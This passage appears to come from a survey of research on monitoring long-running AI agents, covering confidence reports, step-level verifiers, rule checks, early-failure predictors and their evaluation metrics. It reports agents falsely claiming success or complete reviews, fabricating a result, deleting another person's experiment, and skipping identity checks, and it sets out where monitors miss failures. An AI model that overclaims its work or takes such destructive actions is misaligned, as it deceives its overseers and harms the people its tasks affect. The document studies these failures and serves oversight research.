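Confidence fell partway through the run by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop alone is not a sign of trouble. AUROC during the run stayed between 0.49 and 0.64. That is weaker than Li and colleagues' results on TerminalBench, so it isn't safe to assume that early confidence predicts outcomes for coding in general. Predictions made before the work, from the task and the code alone, separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished repair did, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

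Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which an overseer could do by subtracting a fixed number. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, which suggests that the reviewers did find bugs, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

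Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself for its confidence after every tool call and saw the opposite drift in some models. All the Claude Sonnet models tested grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they were going to fail. Of ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The direction of drift depends on the model and perhaps on who is asked, so a falling score is informative only when compared with the same agent's past successes.

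### When the agent has a reason to report success

All of this assumes that the agent's reported confidence reflects its evidence. Training can undermine that if it rewards work that looks finished to a grader, because the agent can then earn reward by claiming success whether or not the work is done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites several reports of this, including cases of fabricated success.

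The paper's own experiment put no pressure on the agents. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The experiment can't show whether training caused the false reports, but either way the remedy is for an overseer to compare the agent's claim with the log.

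A report of success carries little information if the agent nearly always makes one. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four agents working on altered websites declared at least 99% of their runs finished, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Better agents do not necessarily report their failures more often. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and reported failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never reported failure, although 64 of its claims of success were false. False claims were less common in the robot-control tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents claimed success on 15% to 34% of their failed attempts.

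An agent can also be wrong when its evidence supports its claim. Coding agents tend to stop when their own tests pass, and those tests may share the misunderstanding behind the code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the stages that ended with such a pass were correct, and only 24.5% when the previous stage had already failed. Asking for a second look may not help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), models including GPT-6 Astra judged whether finished code was correct, and they were right 53% of the time. A single outside report that verification had failed, followed by one chance to make repairs, raised the share of 20-request projects that agents completed from 51% to 59%.

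An overseer can accidentally encourage an agent to overstate its confidence. If low confidence triggers a restart, and developers later train the agent on the runs that weren't restarted, they may teach it to report high confidence. A reward like Hathidara's avoids this by scoring the agent's stated confidence against the actual outcome, but it requires a reliable outcome label for every run used in training.

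## Checking the steps instead of the result

An overseer who can't rely on the agent's own report can use *process-based checking*, in which a person, another model or a program judges each step by what the agent knew when it took that step. Suppose the billing agent had already seen the date 25/03 in the old database when it decided, at step 40, that the month comes first. There is no 25th month, so the decision was wrong on the evidence, and a checker could flag it 80 steps before the invoices go out. But if the database's documentation had wrongly put the month first, and the agent had seen no date that contradicted it, a checker would count the same decision as correct, even though the invoices would be just as wrong.

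The checker can be a *verifier*, a model that scores the steps or the result of another model's run. It can also be a written rule, such as "send no invoices until the monthly totals match", which a program or a model tests on every action. A verifier can spot mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it can misjudge any step it reads. When a program tests a rule, it gives the same answer every time, though the rule covers only what its author thought of.

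### From maths solutions to agent runs

The idea of checking each step comes from training language models to do maths. *Outcome supervision* rewards the model for a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards it for each correct step. *ProCAP* (2026) traces this line of work to Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. A model trained to score the steps is called a *process reward model*.

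People produced the first labels for such models. PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions, has about 800,000 labelled steps, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Researchers later produced labels automatically by restarting the model many times after the same step and counting how often it reached the right answer. If 14 of 20 attempts succeed after step 5 but only 2 of 20 after step 6, step 6 was probably a mistake. *TRCA* (2026) notes that both methods are expensive. For an agent, every restart also needs a fresh copy of the environment, which in the billing job means another database.

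Longer runs have renewed interest in the idea. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that one verdict at the end of a run carries less information about each step as the number of steps grows. Researchers have since trained process reward models for agents, including Web-Shepherd, which learned from annotated runs on websites, and AgentPRM, which scores the promise and progress of each step. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes both. It also cites evidence that, on maths problems unlike their training data, trained process reward models did worse than general models simply told to look for errors. A verifier trained on coding runs may therefore fail on runs that involve billing records.

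### How long runs go wrong

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on agents' mistakes in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were on command-line tasks from TerminalBench, which they call computer use, and averaged 33 steps. Another 565 were on software repairs, averaging 28 steps, and 102 were on biological data analysis, averaging 10. The longest run had 200 steps.

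Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, rather than just read a file. The decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had then. It must also send the task "away from any path that could still solve it". That last condition can't be meant literally, because some runs with mistakes still succeed. They instead asked model judges whether the step leads the task in an incorrect direction and contributes to a wrong outcome.

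The first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three conditions. Two people looked for it independently in every run, a third settled their disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For the software and computer-use runs, the team took labels for the other steps from two existing datasets, then checked and standardised them. In the science runs, the annotators could see suggestions from models, which may have nudged them toward the same answers.

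The published counts imply this split:

| | Task solved | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains a mistake | 343 | 783 | 1,126 |
| Run contains no labelled mistake | 804 | 588 | 1,392 |
| Total | 1,147 | 1,371 | 2,518 |

These numbers limit how well step checking can predict outcomes. A monitor that flagged every labelled mistake and nothing else would catch 783 of the 1,371 failed runs, a recall of 57%, and raise an alarm on 343 of the 1,147 successful ones, a false alarm rate of 30%. On the software runs, half the failures had no labelled mistake and 44% of the successes had one, so the same monitor would do only slightly better than chance. An alarm about a mistake that the agent later repairs may still be useful, especially if the repair takes a lot of work, but it doesn't mean that the run will fail.

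The agent recovered, meaning it still solved the task, in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, and in 72.6%, it carried on without correcting the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of no recovery, no recognition and carrying on the "failure signature" of long runs, but only 13.7% of the runs with a mistake showed all three. They describe the findings on recovery and recognition as directional because the samples were smaller.

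Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can lead a software agent to the right repair even if it never recognises its original error. Within each type of work, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not (76% and 76% for software, 18% and 16% for computer use). Merely alerting an agent to its mistake may therefore do little to help it recover.

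Wrong steps also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in computer-use runs. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, or 11 to 14 times as often. Some of this clustering must come from errors causing further errors, as when the billing agent builds tables on its misread dates. But the calculation also mixes easy runs, where nearly all steps are correct, with hard runs that have many wrong steps, and that alone would produce some clustering.

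A model then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and computer-use runs into 78 types. A second model often assigned a different type (kappa 0.30), but its labels matched better across ten broad families (0.66), so only the families are reliable enough to use. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, made up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. A monitor that counts rejected commands will therefore often react to the consequences of a bad decision made several steps earlier.

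Checking the last step is a poor way to spot a failing run. About 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct, partly because the figure includes runs with no labelled mistakes, which always end on a correct step.

Agents did real damage in some runs that the benchmarks scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another made up a result instead of computing it. Between 3 and 14 of the more than 1,000 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged the actions, and a pass mark doesn't show which runs those are. Step labels don't reliably identify them either. One of the judges found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and 54% of them were in steps that the annotators had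 labelled correct. A step counts as a mistake if it harms the task, and deleting somebody else's experiment may not harm the agent's own task.

### Can a model find the first mistake?

Rahman and colleagues turned their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, with 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. They gave six leading models the complete record of each run and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none.

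| Judge | Exact step, software | Within three steps, software | Exact step, computer use | Flagged software runs with a mistake | Flagged software runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
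| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

The first three columns of results cover only runs that contain a mistake. The last column is estimated from the published precision and recall.

At best, a judge found the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. People don't always agree on the exact step, so 100% isn't a realistic target. GPT-5.5's score on software more than doubled when answers within three steps counted as correct, and that precision would be enough for an engineer who needs to know where to start reading. All six models predate the GPT-6 generation, and newer ones may do better.

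Every judge was also biased when it only had to say whether a run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged most of the software runs that had one, but also more than half of those that didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a run without a mistake, but it missed two-thirds of the runs with mistakes. If an overseer switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the number of flagged runs could fall sharply even if the agent hadn't changed. A later section explains how to correct a success rate for this kind of bias.

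Rahman and colleagues conclude that the judges detect mistakes much more reliably in computer-use runs, where the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 88.2%. But 541 of the 721 computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 87.2%, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 80% of the clean runs. On software runs, flagging every run would score 67.5%, higher than five of the six models.

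These comparisons would still hold if the data had small errors, which matters because the paper's counts don't all match. It reports selecting 600 software runs for the benchmark from a larger collection that contains only 565.

Live monitoring is harder than the task these judges perform, because a live monitor must decide before the rest of the run is available. Its scores also have no known error rate, which *E-valuator* (2025) describes as a key limitation of verifiers. The section on false alarm rates covers the remedy.

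### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Many steps are neither mistakes nor progress. An agent may follow a sensible link and find that the page no longer exists. Fan and colleagues included a neutral label for such steps in AgentProcessBench, which contains 1,000 runs on research questions and tool-use tasks. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. Every step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

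Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three models, but a separate group who relabelled 100 runs without seeing those labels still agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and handled the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. The second figure isn't directly comparable to the 26.8% on TRAVERSE, because the runs are much shorter and some contain no error, which a judge gets right by finding nothing. Fan and colleagues examined the labels of two judges and found that both had the most trouble with neutral steps. Often nobody can tell whether a search was useful until the agent uses or ignores what it found. Both judges also called too many steps correct. GPT-5.5 had the opposite bias on TRAVERSE, so an overseer needs to measure a judge's bias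 on the runs it will actually monitor.

The share of correct steps is a misleading measure of how a run is going. In one set of tool-use tasks, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the lowest success rate of the five agents tested but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

How the overseer words the question also matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, had models score the actions in 462 runs of a simulated household game. Some of the actions achieved a subgoal, such as heating a mug, while others changed nothing. The researchers showed a model called JEV each complete run and asked one of two questions about every action:

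| Question | Actions that achieved a subgoal | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Asking a model whether the run succeeds barely separates useful actions from useless ones, because the answer is the same for every action in a run. All six models in the test separated them better when asked about the action itself.

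But these judges could see how each run continued. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues picked moments when the agent could easily skip a necessary step, for example by putting the mug on the table without heating it first. In runs that went on to succeed, JEV gave the next action an average score of 0.41 when it saw only the run so far and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The higher scores may be partly due to JEV seeing that the runs had turned out well. Even so, a live monitor is likely to undervalue some useful actions whose purpose only becomes clear later.

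Of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, 588 (43%) have no labelled mistake. In these runs, several weak decisions add up to a failure, though none is clearly wrong on its own. For example, an agent might try one reasonable search after another until its budget runs out. A verifier that looks for a wrong step has nothing to find in such a run, but a missed milestone could still show that the run is failing.

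### A small verifier trained on mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to find mistakes. They trained a verifier called Scout from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with four billion parameters, using 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. They first trained it to imitate step-by-step analyses written by another model that had been given the correct labels. They then used reinforcement learning on the same runs, rewarding Scout when its verdicts matched the labels.

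The choice of reward mattered because about 91% of the steps in the labelled runs are correct. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that the verifier marks correct, and *R*i the share of wrong steps that it marks wrong. If the reward were their average, a verifier that marked every step correct would get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without finding any mistakes. Scout's reward instead uses the product, *R*c × *R*i, which is 0 for that verifier. A verifier that marks 90% of the correct steps correct and catches 40% of the wrong ones has a product of 0.36. The product makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout correctly judges if the run contains a mistake. For a run without mistakes, the product is replaced by a score of 1 if Scout marks every step correct and 0 otherwise.

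According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in science runs, a type of work missing from its training. They then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task:

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash picks an attempt | 80.9% | 77.4% |
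| Gemini 3.1 Pro picks an attempt | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout picks an attempt | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the improvement from 81.8% to 90.2% is seven or eight more solved tasks. The improvement is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best single agent in the comparison, solved 76.8% of them in one attempt, and Scout's choices solved six more.

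Neither result shows that Scout can warn of a failure in time. Choosing the best of several attempts, like measuring agreement between them, is possible only after all of them have finished. The attempts also must not affect each other or the outside world. For example, the billing agent could convert five separate copies of the database and Scout could choose the best one, but only if none of the attempts sent any invoices.

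A general model can also do this job without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare finished attempts on a 20-point scale. They averaged all 20 scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of using only the most likely score. This avoids ties. For two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of them correct, an ordinary five-point judge gave both the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The weighted 20-point score was higher for the correct attempt in 77 of 100. On Terminal-Bench, choosing attempts this way raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have raised it to 92.1%.

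Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the score as an early warning, and they tested it on unfinished runs. They measured how closely the score rose with the step number, using a rank correlation in which 1.0 means that it rose at every step. The average was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones, so the score climbs in much the same way whether a run will succeed or fail. Failed runs might reach lower scores, but the paper shows this in only one example.

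### Written rules on every action

Rules are most useful when an organisation already knows what an agent must not do. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked five rules on 359 runs in which agents handled orders for a simulated online shop. The benchmark, τ²-Bench, had scored 265 of the runs as successes.

| Rule | Successful runs that broke it | Failed runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
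| The order's status permits the operation | 12 | 11 |
| Refunds go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card | 6 | 3 |
| Replacement lists match in length, and a modification changes the item | 3 | 4 |
| The replacement is an available version of the same product | 1 | 1 |
| The quantity is no more than the confirmed count | 0 | 1 |
| At least one of the five | 21 of 265 (8%) | 19 of 94 (20%) |

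The researchers confirmed each violation in the original record of the run. In five of the 21 successful runs, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action, which shows that the tools don't enforce all of the written policy. In the other 16, the software refused at least one request, so the agent had tried something it should have known was not allowed.

Huang and colleagues found the rules by reading the 94 failures and then tested them on the same runs, so the rules would probably catch less than 20% of new failures. They are also a weak failure alarm, since they miss four out of five failed runs.

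An agent can break a rule and still pass its task, as one pair of runs shows. A customer wanted to return two items and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. The other completed the exchange first, and the software then refused the return. Both agents broke the rule about order status, but the second made the exchange the customer preferred and passed.

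Checking more rules can make the share of runs with violations very large. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a model to extract rules from the agents' instructions and check finished runs against them. For airline tasks alone, their system, AgentPex, extracted 104 rules about output and the order of actions. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. But by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it rarely affects the result.

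Other violations in the same data were more serious. Seven times, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. These cases would be hard to notice in a single count of violations that also included hundreds of badly timed messages. Sharma and colleagues recommend ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates so that people don't ignore the alarms. AgentPex's score for following the output rules predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.680.

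Other audits of customer-service agents found similarly high rates. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to compare what agents did and told customers with the policy and the data the agents had retrieved. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes involved a violation, such as inventing a policy or claiming to have done something the log did not show. The researchers also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring, so its "success" label was not fully reliable. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which also counted failed runs, annotations identified at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by one model and 151 of 163 by another.

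The audits used different agents, different versions of the benchmark and, most importantly, different rules, so the gap between 8% and more than 80% doesn't mean that some agents behave ten times worse. A violation rate is only informative alongside the list of rules and the method of checking them. It can be useful for comparing two versions of an agent against the same list.

Unlike a judge that reads the finished run, a program can test rules before an action takes effect. In the billing job, a program could hold back the invoices at step 120 until the monthly totals match. The program also has to handle missing evidence. When the agent had not looked up the facts that a rule depends on, Huang and colleagues recorded a verdict of "unknown" instead of treating the rule as satisfied. If the billing agent never compared the totals, the program should block the invoices until the agent does.

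## Predicting failure from the first part of a run

Rules and step checks only work if a person or a model can recognise a bad step. An overseer with an archive of finished runs can instead train a program to identify which beginnings tend to end in failure.

### Learning from outcomes alone

The basic method needs only the logs of past runs and their final verdicts. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 billing jobs, 300 of which failed. A program cuts each run into prefixes (step 1, steps 1 to 2, steps 1 to 3 and so on) and labels each one with the run's final verdict. A failed job of 200 steps therefore provides 200 examples labeled "failure". A model learns to predict the label from the prefix. During a new job, the overseer runs the model after every step to get a risk score.

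Many prefixes are labeled as failures even though they end before the mistake. The billing agent misreads the dates at step 40, but the 39 prefixes before that also count as failures. These labels are still sound for estimating probabilities, because if 30% of the jobs that begin in a certain way go on to fail, 0.3 is the right score for that beginning. But the model has to learn which few of the many steps matter.

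In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how few turns in a failed run are clearly relevant to the failure. They had three language models read failed agent runs and failed conversations from five data sets and rate each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. Depending on the data set, only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The models had each run's outcome when they rated it, which may have biased the ratings, though people who checked 50 of the runs found the same pattern. If this pattern is typical, a predictor will often have little evidence to use in the first half of a run, however well it is trained.

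### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard, whose rule checks came up in the previous section, is mainly a trained predictor. It processes each step in the same way.

First, the monitor turns the step into a *step record* with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Log formats differ between benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues had a language model propose, once per benchmark, where to find each field. They then fixed that mapping, and the live monitor never calls a language model. A standard formula converts the record into 4,096 numbers based on counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones.

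A small neural network then gives the record a probability for each of 16 *learned events* (32 for TerminalBench). The network learns these events together with the risk score, with no definitions set in advance. It therefore groups steps by what they imply about failure, and two quite different actions can count as the same event.

A second network, a *gated recurrent unit*, keeps a summary of the events so far and updates it after every step. It converts the summary into a risk score between 0 and 1. An event's effect on the score can therefore depend on the events before it. For example, a rejected command can raise the score less after ten successful commands than after ten rejected ones.

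The *warning horizon*, *H*, determines what the score predicts. For a run of *T* steps, the training label at step *t* is 1 if the run fails and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise. With *H* = 3, only the prefixes ending at steps 197 to 200 of the failed billing job get the label 1. The first 196 get the label 0, including the 157 that contain the misread dates. A short horizon therefore trains a model to detect runs that are about to fail. With *H* = ∞, all 200 prefixes get the label 1, as in the basic recipe. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon.

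Finally, they set the alarm threshold on successful runs held out from training, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10%. The next section explains what this kind of threshold guarantees.

They tested the system on 62,227 runs from four benchmarks, keeping a tenth of the runs for the final test:

| Benchmark | Recall, *H* = 3 | Lead, *H* = 3 | Recall, *H* = ∞ | Lead, *H* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 0.04 | 66% | 0.40 |
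| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 0.17 | 88% | 0.55 |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74% | 0.06 | 70% | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 0.22 | 88% | 0.62 |

The actual false alarm rates for these settings were between 7% and 12%. Averaged over all the horizons tested, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench.

*Lead* here is the fraction of a run's steps still to come at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs. A failed run without an alarm counts as zero. An alarm at step 60 of the billing job would have a lead of 0.70. An average of 0.40 could mean that every failed run had 40% of its steps left, or that half had 80% left and the monitor raised no alarm for the other half.

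PrefixGuard's lead, averaged over horizons, was 0.15 to 0.39, depending on the benchmark. Four older methods for monitoring business processes and computer logs had leads of 0.03 to 0.12. One of them, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with a lead of only 0.04 to 0.08, or about one step in a 20-step run. PrefixGuard with *H* = 3 does little better on WebArena, where runs average nine steps and a lead of 0.04 is about a third of a step.

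A recurrent network that received the step records directly, without the learned events, ranked prefixes slightly better, so the events did not cause the improvement. Huang and colleagues use events because they can also draw a small diagram of states from them, which shows an engineer where a run went wrong. The diagram has between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the setting. They illustrate its use with two attempts at the same phone-support task. Both agents made the same diagnosis and topped up the customer's data. One then checked the network mode, switched the phone from 2G to a faster network and restored its picture messages. The other repeated earlier repairs and never changed the network mode. The first alarm on that run came at step 13, and the agent handed the customer over at step 20 with the problem unresolved.

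But every task in the test also appears in the training data. The model trained on 24,077 runs of TerminalBench's 89 tasks, about 270 per task, so it could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks.

### Giving the predictor better labels

Other researchers have tried to make the model give more weight to the informative parts of a run, and Baidya and colleagues did so without collecting new labels. Their model learns a risk score and a weight for each turn by making the weighted sum of the scores over a finished run match the run's outcome. Turns that help explain outcomes get large weights. A second model learns to estimate the weights from the prefix alone, and the system combines the result with an ordinary prefix score. This raised the best achievable accuracy from 70% to 81% on customer-support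 conversations, but by only two percentage points on each of the two sets of agent runs.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed how prefixes are labelled. A language model read each failed run and marked the first critical error that the agent never corrected. They labelled prefixes that ended before that error "on track", even though the run failed. In the billing job, the first 39 prefixes would count as on track. In a check on 150 runs, the model's choice was within one step of a human's in 80% of cases.

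With ordinary outcome labels and an alarm threshold of 0.5, Pan and colleagues' predictor would have stopped 87% to 93% of the successful runs. With the new labels, it would have stopped about 28%. Part of that drop occurs because relabelling removes many "failure" labels, which lowers scores in general, so fewer reach a fixed threshold. Their figures at a fixed false alarm rate are more useful. If the overseer accepts stopping 20% of successful runs, the predictor catches about 44% of failures, counting only alarms at or after the marked error. The 44% figure is slightly optimistic because they chose each threshold on the same runs they used to measure the result.

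*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate labels. Its monitor, FailFast, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the last eight steps of a coding run. To create the labels, the researchers replayed the agent's commands, extracted the unfinished repair at each point, and ran the benchmark's hidden tests on it. The monitor learned to estimate how many of the tests that a correct repair should fix would already pass. It also trained on pairs of runs at the same task, one successful and one failed, cut at a similar stage. Since both runs in a pair have the same bug report, the model can't tell them apart by how hard the task is.

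FailFast raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. In replays of old logs, at a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 45.5% of the failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the model whose runs it had trained on, compared with 29.9% for a step counter. Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs, allowing a 25% false alarm rate and letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the old one's edits. The share of bugs solved rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, and token use rose by 44%. Restarting from nothing after the same alarms solved 66.8%, so nearly all the benefit came from the saved edits.

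### Reading the model's internals, and cheaper monitors

A *hidden-state probe* is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure in two simulated environments, a crafting game and an online shop, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length. That classifier was barely better than chance in the first round and took three or four rounds to become useful. The probes performed as well in the first round as the classifier did in its best round.

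In the best case, stopping runs that the probes flagged as likely to fail saved 60.2% of the tokens while letting about 90% of successful runs finish. In the worst case, it saved 24.7%. The probes were tested on tasks they had not been trained on, but the agents were small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

A monitor also has to cost less than it saves. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to read an agent's last three actions and results every three steps, starting at step 5. They trained the models on 4,867 programming tasks and tested them on others. On runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, training raised the AUROC at step 5 from 0.49 to 0.64, and each check cost about $0.0002. On the same kind of test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, Claude Opus 5 as the monitor gave the best ranking in the study but raised the cost per solved task by 35%, because its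 fees exceeded the savings.

StopLoss lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% for Luna on SWE-bench Verified by stopping 5% of the failing runs and 1% of the successful ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the saving was 24%. But the monitor also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, which would outweigh the saving for a company that needs those repairs.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts outcomes early to make benchmarks cheaper to run. One classifier predicts success and another predicts failure, and the system ends a run as soon as either prediction passes a confidence threshold. Both classifiers use counts of actions and errors, the timing of the first edit or test, and the text of the task and the log. Across three benchmarks, stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predicted outcomes were right 89% to 97% of the time. The classifiers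 were not trained on runs by the agent they were scoring, but they were trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks.

Sharing tasks does no harm when the purpose is benchmarking. If every agent fails a certain task, evaluators can record another failure and move on, whether the evidence came from the run or from the task's history. But the source of the evidence matters a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to stop a particular run.

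### A failing run or a hard task?

Recall the two Django tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Give every run of the first task a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9, without looking at any of the runs. Altogether there are 10 failures and 10 successes, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit toward AUROC |
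|---|---|---|---|
| second task | first task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| first task | second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| first task | first task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| second task | second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

Pooled AUROC is (81 + 0 + 4.5 + 4.5)/100 = 0.90. Within-task AUROC uses only the last two rows, where every pair is a tie, so it is 0.50.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the relation as a weighted average:

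*A*pool = *w* · *A*within + (1 − *w*) · *A*cross

Here *A*cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks or different models, and *w* is the share of all pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. A model that fails a task *P* times and succeeds *N* times contributes *P* × *N* such pairs, so *w* is the sum of these products divided by the total number of failures times the total number of successes. In the Django example, *w* is 18/100, *A*cross is 81/82, and 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 gives 0.90 again.

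*w* shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. It is at most 0.0016 in the data sets for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it. If the ranking of same-task pairs went from pure guessing to perfect, that change alone would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.001. A pooled AUROC of 0.90 is therefore compatible with almost any ability to tell good runs from bad ones at the same task.

### What remains within one task

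To measure that ability, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times:

| Source of the runs | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | three Llama 3 models |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B |

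They trained predictors on features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the log, always testing on tasks that the predictor had not trained on. They also cut every run after a fixed number of turns, as a live monitor would have to. On the Llama 3 runs, the signal was weak at first and grew:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
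| After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| After 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Task's failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

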